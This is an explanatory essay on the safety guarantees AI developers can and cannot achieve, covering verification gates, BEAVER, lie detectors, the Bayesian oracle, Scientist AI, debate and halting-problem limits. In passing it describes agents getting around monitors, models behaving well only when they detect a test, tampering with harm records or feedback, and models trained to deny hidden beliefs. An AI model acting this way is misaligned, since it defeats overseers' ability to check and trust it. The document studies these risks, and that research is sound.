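# What Safety Guarantees AI Designers Can Achieve, and What They Can Only Describe

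## What a safety guarantee is and what limits it

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that a stated property holds for a stated set of situations, under stated assumptions. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must support such claims to a certifying body before their products go into service. AI developers can seldom do the same, because the most capable AI systems learn their behaviour from data and no engineer has written down the rules that govern it. Developers rely mostly on testing instead. Researchers have described other designs whose safety they could prove mathematically, but those designs are still far from the systems companies build.

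A guarantee has four parts: the property, the set of cases it covers, its strength (whether the property always holds or holds with a stated probability) and the assumptions behind it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its developers may conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The property here is driving without needing the test driver to step in, the cases are roads of the same kind, and the strength is a probability. The conclusion also assumes that other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. Once people get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test would then no longer be enough to support the conclusion.

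### Specification, world model and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, that combine three components to replace testing with mathematics. One is a specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour. Some specifications fit in a line of code, such as a rule that no payment may exceed 500 euros. Others are hard to state formally, and automatic translation does not yet help much. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs) and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

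A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can relate the system's inputs to its outputs but cannot cover outcomes, such as whether somebody comes to harm. World models can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much this weakens a guarantee in a simple case. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step, a property proved to hold throughout 1,000 steps is guaranteed to do so in reality only with a probability of about 0.90.

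The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it accepts every true one. These are the standard definitions, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) restates for neural networks. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Safety depends on soundness, but an incomplete verifier is less useful because it rejects some safe systems.

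Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attack tools are at levels 4 and 5. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; a proof that this probability is zero is a special case. In their ranking, a strong guarantee requires at least level 8.

Even a perfect verifier checks a mathematical object, not the physical machine in the data centre. The proof applies to that machine only if everything in the trusted base works as assumed. The trusted base usually includes the specification, the world model, the verifier, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the processor.

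### Empirical, distributional and universal claims

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, order guarantees by the adversarial scenarios that each one covers. An empirical claim reports how many failures testers saw in the cases they tried. A distributional claim states how often failures occur when inputs come from a given probability distribution. A universal claim covers every case in a defined set, usually by proof. If S(γ) stands for the scenarios about which a guarantee γ makes a claim, then

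S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal),

and each set is normally larger than the one before it.

The ordering reflects only coverage. A universal claim depends on a description of the system, while a test runs the actual system, including its bugs. If the description is poor, a proof may be less useful than a few thousand tests.

Moon and Varshney also assign each safety method a ceiling. Methods that act on the AI model itself can support distributional claims at most, because each depends on some property of learned behaviour that nobody has verified. This ceiling is too low for small networks. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists many verifiers that prove a property of a neural network for every input in a defined region. Moon and Varshney are also rather generous to safety training when they class it as distributional if its assumptions hold, because such training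 makes failures rarer but provides no figure for how rare.

### An agent that may e-mail only the addresses on a list

An AI agent is a language model that software allows to act through tools. The example here is an agent with access to a company's mail account. It reads incoming messages, drafts replies and sends them. The company keeps a list of permitted addresses, and the safety property is that the agent never e-mails anyone else. The numbers in the claims below are invented.

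| Strength | Claim | Cases covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | In 10,000 test tasks the agent e-mailed nobody off the list | Those 10,000 runs | The logs recorded every message |
| Distributional | With 95% confidence, the agent e-mails someone off the list in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 | Tasks from a stated distribution | Real tasks follow that distribution |
| Universal | Whatever the model outputs, no message leaves for an address off the list | Every possible output | Every route out passes through a verified program |

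The same 10,000 runs could support both the empirical and the distributional claim. For the distributional claim, the testers must also draw the tasks at random from the distribution they name.

Wadhwa and colleagues computed a claim of this kind about a related property, the leaking of private e-mail addresses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their verifier, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A checking program sorts the finished responses into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55, the unacceptable ones 0.25, and the unfinished ones 0.20. The true probability of an acceptable response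 is then certain to lie between 0.55 and 0.75, because the calculation does not rely on sampling.

For the privacy test, each prompt showed a model five names with their addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company e-mail, and then a sixth name. A response failed if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a distribution of such requests wrapped in adversarial instructions, and tested five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They found with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution had a greater than 10% chance of producing one of those addresses. This result certifies a danger rather than safety, but it has the form a distributional guarantee needs. It holds only for those weights, that distribution of prompts, one way of sampling tokens, and responses of at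 most 16 tokens.

Making a universal claim about the mail agent requires changing its design. The developers put an ordinary program, called a gate, between the model and the mail server. The model passes the gate an address and a text, and the gate sends the message only if the address is on the list. A proof about the gate can allow for any output from the model, so it holds whether the model is highly capable, badly trained or under an attacker's influence. Moon and Varshney proved a rule of this type for a small agent framework.

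Their proof assumes what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified program. If the mail agent also has a general command line, it may reach a mail server by another route. The list is also part of the trusted base. If one entry is a mailing list with 500 subscribers, each message sent to it reaches 500 people even though the proof still holds.

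A guarantee about addresses also does not ensure that the agent does its job. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. Because the agent found other unsafe routes, in most settings it still completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. This result comes from a single study and has not yet been replicated.

### Why "never deceives the recipient" has no comparable proof

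Suppose the agent tells a customer on the list that his refund went out on Monday. The gate compares the address, finds it on the list, and sends the message. The gate could not determine from the text whether the message deceives him, because that depends on whether the refund went out, what the model took to be true, and what the customer will now believe. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their method.

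Researchers do not agree on what counts as deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formal definition with three conditions: the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision, the target holds a false belief about some proposition, and the speaker does not believe that proposition. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) counts observable behaviour, including fabricated information, biased reasoning and a failure to admit uncertainty, without assuming anything about belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) covers only knowing falsehoods, which leaves out deceptive intent and statements that are true but misleading. An agent that honestly gets the refund date wrong does not deceive under the formal definition, but a made-up date could count as deception under the behavioural one. Anyone trying to prove that an agent does not deceive would have to choose one of these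 definitions and defend the choice.

Applying most of the definitions also requires knowing what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals, because context easily changes them and models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests how well current tools detect lies by AI models. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to act on a belief and deny it when asked. One assumed that the user was a woman, chose French word endings to match, and then claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the hidden belief. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, two earlier lie detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50 on these models,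 and a new one scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Better detectors would not solve the whole problem. To score a detector, researchers need models they know are lying, but establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that this limits the tests to lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

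A developer could still use BEAVER to bound how often some fixed classifier flags the agent's messages as deceptive. The bound would be sound, but it would describe how the classifier labels messages, not whether they are deceptive. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise note that their own results hold only relative to the specification that the checking program encodes.

### How developers make a frontier model

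A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models learn to perform tasks from data rather than hand-written instructions. When a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better.

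Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights a little towards the right answer. By the end it can continue almost any text plausibly, including text that its developers do not want it to write. In later training, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, people or a program score the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

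A developer who wants the mail agent to write only to the addresses on its list can train it on tasks that give it a reason to write to others, and give it a low score whenever it does. The agent will then write to other addresses less often, but no one has written the rule into it. Training produces a tendency spread over billions of weights, so an engineer cannot open a file and check the line about addresses.

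### Training methods, hardware and data

Training methods are one limit on what designers can guarantee. Reinforcement learning improves a model's score on training tasks, but the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Even if the score captured the goal exactly, the model might learn something else. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback could take control of the feedback, since that would also produce a high score. No current training method can guarantee that a frontier model will have a property the developer specifies.

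Hardware also limits guarantees, through numerical precision and computing time. A proof about a network usually concerns the exact function that the weights define, but processors round their numbers, so the deployed network computes something slightly different. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that an adversary can exploit this discrepancy to get wrong results from every sound verifier its authors know of. Exact verification of a common type of network is also NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm handles every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. Language models are harder still to verify because they have so many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 16 tokens, and a business e-mail runs to hundreds of tokens. BEAVER checks the likely responses and leaves the probability of the rest unresolved.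 Its longest responses had 32 tokens and took about two minutes per prompt.

Data limits a safety guarantee because every training set and every test is finite. Any conclusion drawn from them assumes that later inputs resemble earlier ones, so it may fail under distribution shift, when later inputs differ. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Models can also react to the test itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. With this evaluation awareness, a mail agent might respect its list in every test only because it detects that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

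These limits affect some properties more than others. A rule about addresses avoids most of them once a gate enforces it, because the safety argument no longer depends on the model. A rule about deception is subject to all of them and also lacks an agreed specification. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's whole task, so it is more useful to compare individual properties by the strongest claim anyone can support now and what a stronger claim would require.

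## Safer designs described in principle, and the objections to them

To make a stronger claim about a property like deception, designers need a different kind of AI system, or at least a different way of training one. Researchers have described several such designs in mathematical detail. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks a system's proposed actions before the system takes them. The Bayesian oracle and its successor, Scientist AI, estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Debate trains two AI systems to find the flaws in each other's arguments. All of these designs rest on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for a frontier model.

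### Guaranteed safe AI

The world model, the specification and the verifier together filter the plans that the AI system proposes. For each plan, the verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow and compares those outcomes with the specification. If the verifier can prove that the plan meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below an agreed limit, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler backup system takes over. The guarantee does not depend on how developers made the AI system, so they can use a frontier model that nobody understands and still have a proof for each plan that goes ahead.

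Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or shut down. Errors in the world model then have less time to accumulate. In the earlier example, cutting the period from 1,000 steps to 100 raises the guaranteed probability from about 0.90 to 0.99.

They rank world models and specifications as well as verifiers, by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

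| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rate the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against known ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from a template |
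| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks that use inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
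| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The gate in the mail example has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier, and it needs almost no world model. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to verify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The verifier would need a detailed model of that person's circumstances. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

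Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. They would have to learn models of people and economies from data, which would usually put those models at level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but fewer plans will pass as the list grows.

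Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. They would start with simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors, prove from physics that each one meets its specification, and build larger systems from these parts. Dalrymple and colleagues list some of the intended products, including DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs where possible. An AI system could write both the program and the proof. Nobody would need to trust that system, because a checker of a few hundred lines can verify the proof.

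Dalrymple and colleagues define the components a guarantee must have, but do not prove that anyone can obtain one for a general-purpose system. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has funded work on these components. The review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that specifications were still the weakest component in 2026.

### The Bayesian oracle

Several theories of how the world works may fit the available data and still disagree about whether an action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others can outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the danger, but it will approve very few actions.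 The paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

The oracle starts with a list of theories and gives each theory τ a prior weight P(τ). As data D arrive, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ).

It then ranks the theories by these new weights, called posteriors. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time step and for every action:

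P(harm | τ*) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) among the theories kept,

provided that α < δ · P(τ*).

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior, 1/P(τ* | D), never rises on average as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior therefore never falls below δ · P(τ*). This bound is more than α, and all the posteriors add up to 1, so the oracle keeps the true theory as long as this bound holds. The largest estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

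Suppose four theories have posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and give an action a 1%, 20%, 90% and 0% chance of causing harm, respectively. The posterior-weighted average is about 14%. With α = 0.1, the oracle keeps the first two theories and the bound is 20%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps the third theory, and the bound rises to 90%.

The condition requires α to be very small. If the oracle starts with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. A realistic list of theories would be far longer. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. An oracle with α below that number would keep almost every theory that the data had not ruled out, and some of those theories would probably predict disaster from any action.

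The true theory must also be on the list. If it is missing and the data are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior settles on the listed theories closest to the truth. A theory can be closest because it predicts ordinary events well, yet still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the bound on harm does not follow.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward causes an explosion and ends the round. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 possible rules determined the rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, an oracle with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the oracle did about as well as simple averaging. Many agents died even with a guardrail that was given the true rule, when it allowed actions with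 a 10% risk. Twenty-five such actions in a row carry a combined risk of about 93%, so limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the risk of a whole deployment.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theory "this variable shows when harm has occurred" and the theory "this variable shows when someone has recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the recording works. Once the recording fails, the theory about records fits better. With a small enough α, the oracle keeps both theories until the first failure, so it can still block the first attempt at tampering.

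Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to compute the posteriors and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

### Scientist AI

The later work replaces the explicit list of theories with a neural network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called the Predictor, which would estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The Predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a design that separates predicting the world from acting in it.

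The training data distinguish facts from claims. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several, gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The data record that the company said so, and the Predictor must work out separately whether the product is safe. In the mail example, the Predictor would estimate the probability that the refund went out on Monday, whereas an ordinary language model mainly learns how likely people are to write that it did. An ordinary program around the Predictor would query it for the probability that an action will cause harm, and block the action if that risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing.

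Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It even rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy in use, since a Predictor can become more accurate by making its predictions come true. The argument is that without such rewards, nothing would lead the Predictor to acquire goals.

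Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail carries more than a set level of risk. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

The definition of R groups randomly initialised Predictors by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the correct posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

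The inequality is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but they do not measure them. For R, they consider only harms that would require a Predictor to underestimate the danger on a whole series of related questions, and random errors seldom produce that pattern. Rarity alone would not be enough, because training finds accurate Predictors even though they are extremely rare among random networks. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare only Predictors with the same loss. For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal towards dangerous Predictors.

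One objection is that a network might develop a goal of its own during training and hide it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal the goal in the written explanations the design requires or have to keep making coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They accept that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words.

The earlier theorem about the Bayesian oracle bounds the probability of harm under the true theory, whereas this one measures danger by the posterior, the best estimate that the prior and the data allow. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor may approve an action that causes it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from the guarantee, along with misuse, adversarial inputs and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

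By July 2026 the design was still a set of requirements, with no finished algorithm for marking facts and claims in the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

### Debate as a training method

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a human judge rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They narrow their disagreement to a single point, such as which version of a library the company runs, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

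Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very complex questions in this way, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters' computing power is limited, as it is in practice, a dishonest one can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, so the honest debater cannot say which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments.

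A version from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument, which gives up most of the efficiency. The 2025 version keeps the short debates but gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and the estimator states how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim under debate is too high, too low or about right, and splits its argument for that claim into q smaller claims.
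3. The estimator gives probabilities for these smaller claims.
4. The prover earns a reward if the new probabilities show that it judged the earlier one correctly.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and the process repeats for d rounds, until a person judges the last claim directly.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the prime number example, it can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. The prover cannot find the error either, so it cannot point to a probability that is far off, and it gets almost no reward.

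An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 when two thirds of them do. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the result. The method tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct.

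The main result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as it can. If the prover can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is stable, then at every such equilibrium the prover's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε. These two conditions must hold for all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and the players must be within the same margin of their best possible payoffs. For ρ = 4, five rounds and a 95% guarantee, both the fraction and the margin are about 0.0000024.

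Training may never get that close to an equilibrium. Gradient-based training improves each player in small steps while the other player also changes, and the theorem doesn't show that this process ends at an equilibrium. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by describing a procedure for constructing it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run that procedure, because every step needs the true answers. They suggest monitoring the prover's average payoff, which drops below a known level if its answers are often wrong. This check works only if the estimator is already strong, since a dishonest prover can score well against a weak one.

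The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. The bound on its size grows with 2^(3q) and, at the accuracy the theorem requires, with ρ^(2d). Checking every part of the argument takes about q^d steps. For ρ = 4, the bound therefore guarantees a saving only when q is above 16, and 2^(3q) is then more than 10^15. A better construction might need much less computing power.

An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out another problem, which is that a debate in which everyone is honest may still reveal information that should have stayed private.

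### Objections about physics, biology and cost

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world needs a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such set. A proof also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and the available data are usually poor. For example, a model of how a drug acts in the body is of limited use without detailed measurements of the patient.

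Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes similar points in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification but thinks that some papers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He argues that a world model does not remove the difficulty, because someone must still show that it matches reality. His main example is the proposal that DNA synthesisers should prove that their products are safe for people. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he estimates that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

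Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems whose safety they can prove, so they do not have to verify existing ones. The same reply applies to the objection from undecidability, which is that no method can verify every possible program. He added that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure by making software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. He expects AI systems to make the necessary proofs easy to produce.

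His reply answers the objection about the size of language models, because the verifier can check a plan, a program or a chip design without examining the billions of weights that produced it. It also answers much of Dickson's case where engineers control what they build, because they can choose parts that behave predictably, allow a margin for error, and measure the few starting conditions that matter.

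The reply is weaker for systems that nobody designed. Nobody can calculate what a new protein will do in the human body from the laws of particle physics alone. The same problem arises in software when a proof has to cover other people's systems. A company can prove that its mail gate writes only to listed addresses. But to prove that no message will ever crash a recipient's mail program, it would need a model of that program, including its undiscovered bugs.

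The dispute about DNA synthesis depends on what has to be proved. A synthesiser could be proved to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof requires hardly any biology, but it does not cover new pathogens. Proving that every permitted sequence is safe for people would require the knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it accurate. The second is that an AI system can carry out a complicated harmful plan only if the world is predictable enough for planning, in which case a good world model must be possible. The second answer is not fully convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve, while an attacker needs only one plan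 that works.

None of these answers addresses Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition. He doubts that hand-written or verified programs will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If they do not, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks will remain.

### Whether a developer could afford to build them

In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposed designs for safe advanced AI on four criteria. A design has outer alignment if people would be happy with a system that actually pursued its training objective, and inner alignment if training would produce such a system. It has training competitiveness if a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the work that people want from advanced AI. A safe design that is not competitive may still prevent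 no harm, because other developers will build something else.

Guaranteed safe AI does well on training competitiveness, since developers can keep the models they have. The extra work is in writing specifications and proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this work to shrink over time, because developers can reuse specifications and tools for each new system, whereas they must repeat tests every time. Performance depends on the task. In one of their examples, translating a program from C into Rust, the original program largely serves as the specification, so a language model can do the translation and a verifier can check that the two programs behave alike. For a general office assistant, a strict verifier would reject many useful actions because it could not prove them safe.

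Scientist AI requires more of a developer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that such designs depart from how leading models are usually trained, and that the long-term plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch. Bengio and colleagues confirm that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. They argue that, with the same data and computing power, the Predictor could in principle predict text as well as current models, but they have not tested this. A developer would also have to train the Predictor without reinforcement learning on outcomes.

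Users would then have a system that answers questions, but many want one that acts. Hatfield-Dodds points out that the difference is small in practice, because someone can repeatedly ask such a tool for the best next action and automatically carry out the answer. The theorem about the Predictor does not cover the resulting agent. A developer could adopt part of the design at lower cost by using a Predictor as a guardrail for its existing agent.

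Debate is the closest of these designs to current practice, because it needs only two models and a new way of rewarding them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as ρᵈ, which is 1,024 for ρ = 4 and d = 5 rounds. They suggest using a separate proof checker for unstable arguments, such as long mathematical proofs. Inner alignment is the harder criterion for debate to meet, because the theorems cover questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. A model could meet their conditions throughout training and still give dishonest answers to other questions later.

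## What impossibility theorems rule out

The objections in the previous section concern what engineers know and what companies can afford. Other critics argue that some safety guarantees would be impossible even with unlimited knowledge and money. Their arguments go back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can correctly answer certain questions about every program. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply his result, and related ones by the logician Kurt Gödel, to AI safety. Their theorems are mostly correct, but some of the authors draw conclusions that the theorems do not support.

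### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of determining, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program does not always give the answer, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program G that reads any program's code and uses D to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if D's output is "stops", and stops if D's output is "runs forever". When G is given its own code, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

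In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This is known as Rice's theorem. It applies to "never outputs an address that is off the list", but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which depends on the program's text and can be checked by a simple program that counts lines.

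### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's argument to harmful acts. In the mail example, suppose that a perfect safety checker could read any program and always tell correctly whether it will ever e-mail an address off the company's list. That checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
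2. Write a new program that first runs M on w in isolation, so that M cannot send anything.
3. Add an instruction that e-mails an outsider once M has stopped.
4. Give the new program to the safety checker.

The new program is unsafe if and only if M stops on w, so a perfect safety checker could be used to determine whether M stops on w. No algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so no perfect safety checker exists. The argument works for any forbidden act that some program can perform, as long as running M first doesn't perform the act or prevent it afterwards.

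Short, readable programs can cause the same difficulty. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation. In the same test, a comparison program that searched for a square of at least one million performed the forbidden act at step 1,001.

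### Why a test can refute safety and a proof can establish it

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a preprint from November 2026, explain the difference through the logical form of the two claims. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after running on input x for s steps, has performed the forbidden act. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. Then

P is unsafe: there are an x and an s for which Viol(P, x, s) is true;

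P is safe: for every x and every s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.

Logicians call a claim of the first form Σ1 and a claim of the second form Π1. A single run that ends in a violation proves the Σ1 claim and refutes the Π1 claim. A run without a violation covers only one input and one number of steps, so 10,000 such runs still leave infinitely many cases unchecked.

A proof can cover all of these cases in a few lines, usually by finding an invariant, which is a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step of the program and rules out a violation. For the mail gate, the invariant is "every message sent so far went to an address on the list". It is true at the start because the gate has sent nothing. It remains true after every step because the only instruction that sends mail runs immediately after the gate has found the address on the list. (The code must also stop anyone from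 changing the list between the check and the sending.) The invariant therefore holds after any number of steps, whatever the model writes.

Turing's theorem does not conflict with this proof. It shows that every method fails on some program, but that program may differ from one method to another. Kang and Kim call it a misreading to infer that nobody can prove a particular program safe.

Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and performs a forbidden act if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Stronger axioms can prove it, but the same problem arises for a program that searches the stronger axioms for a contradiction. Engineers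 have little reason to include such a search in an AI system such as a mail agent.

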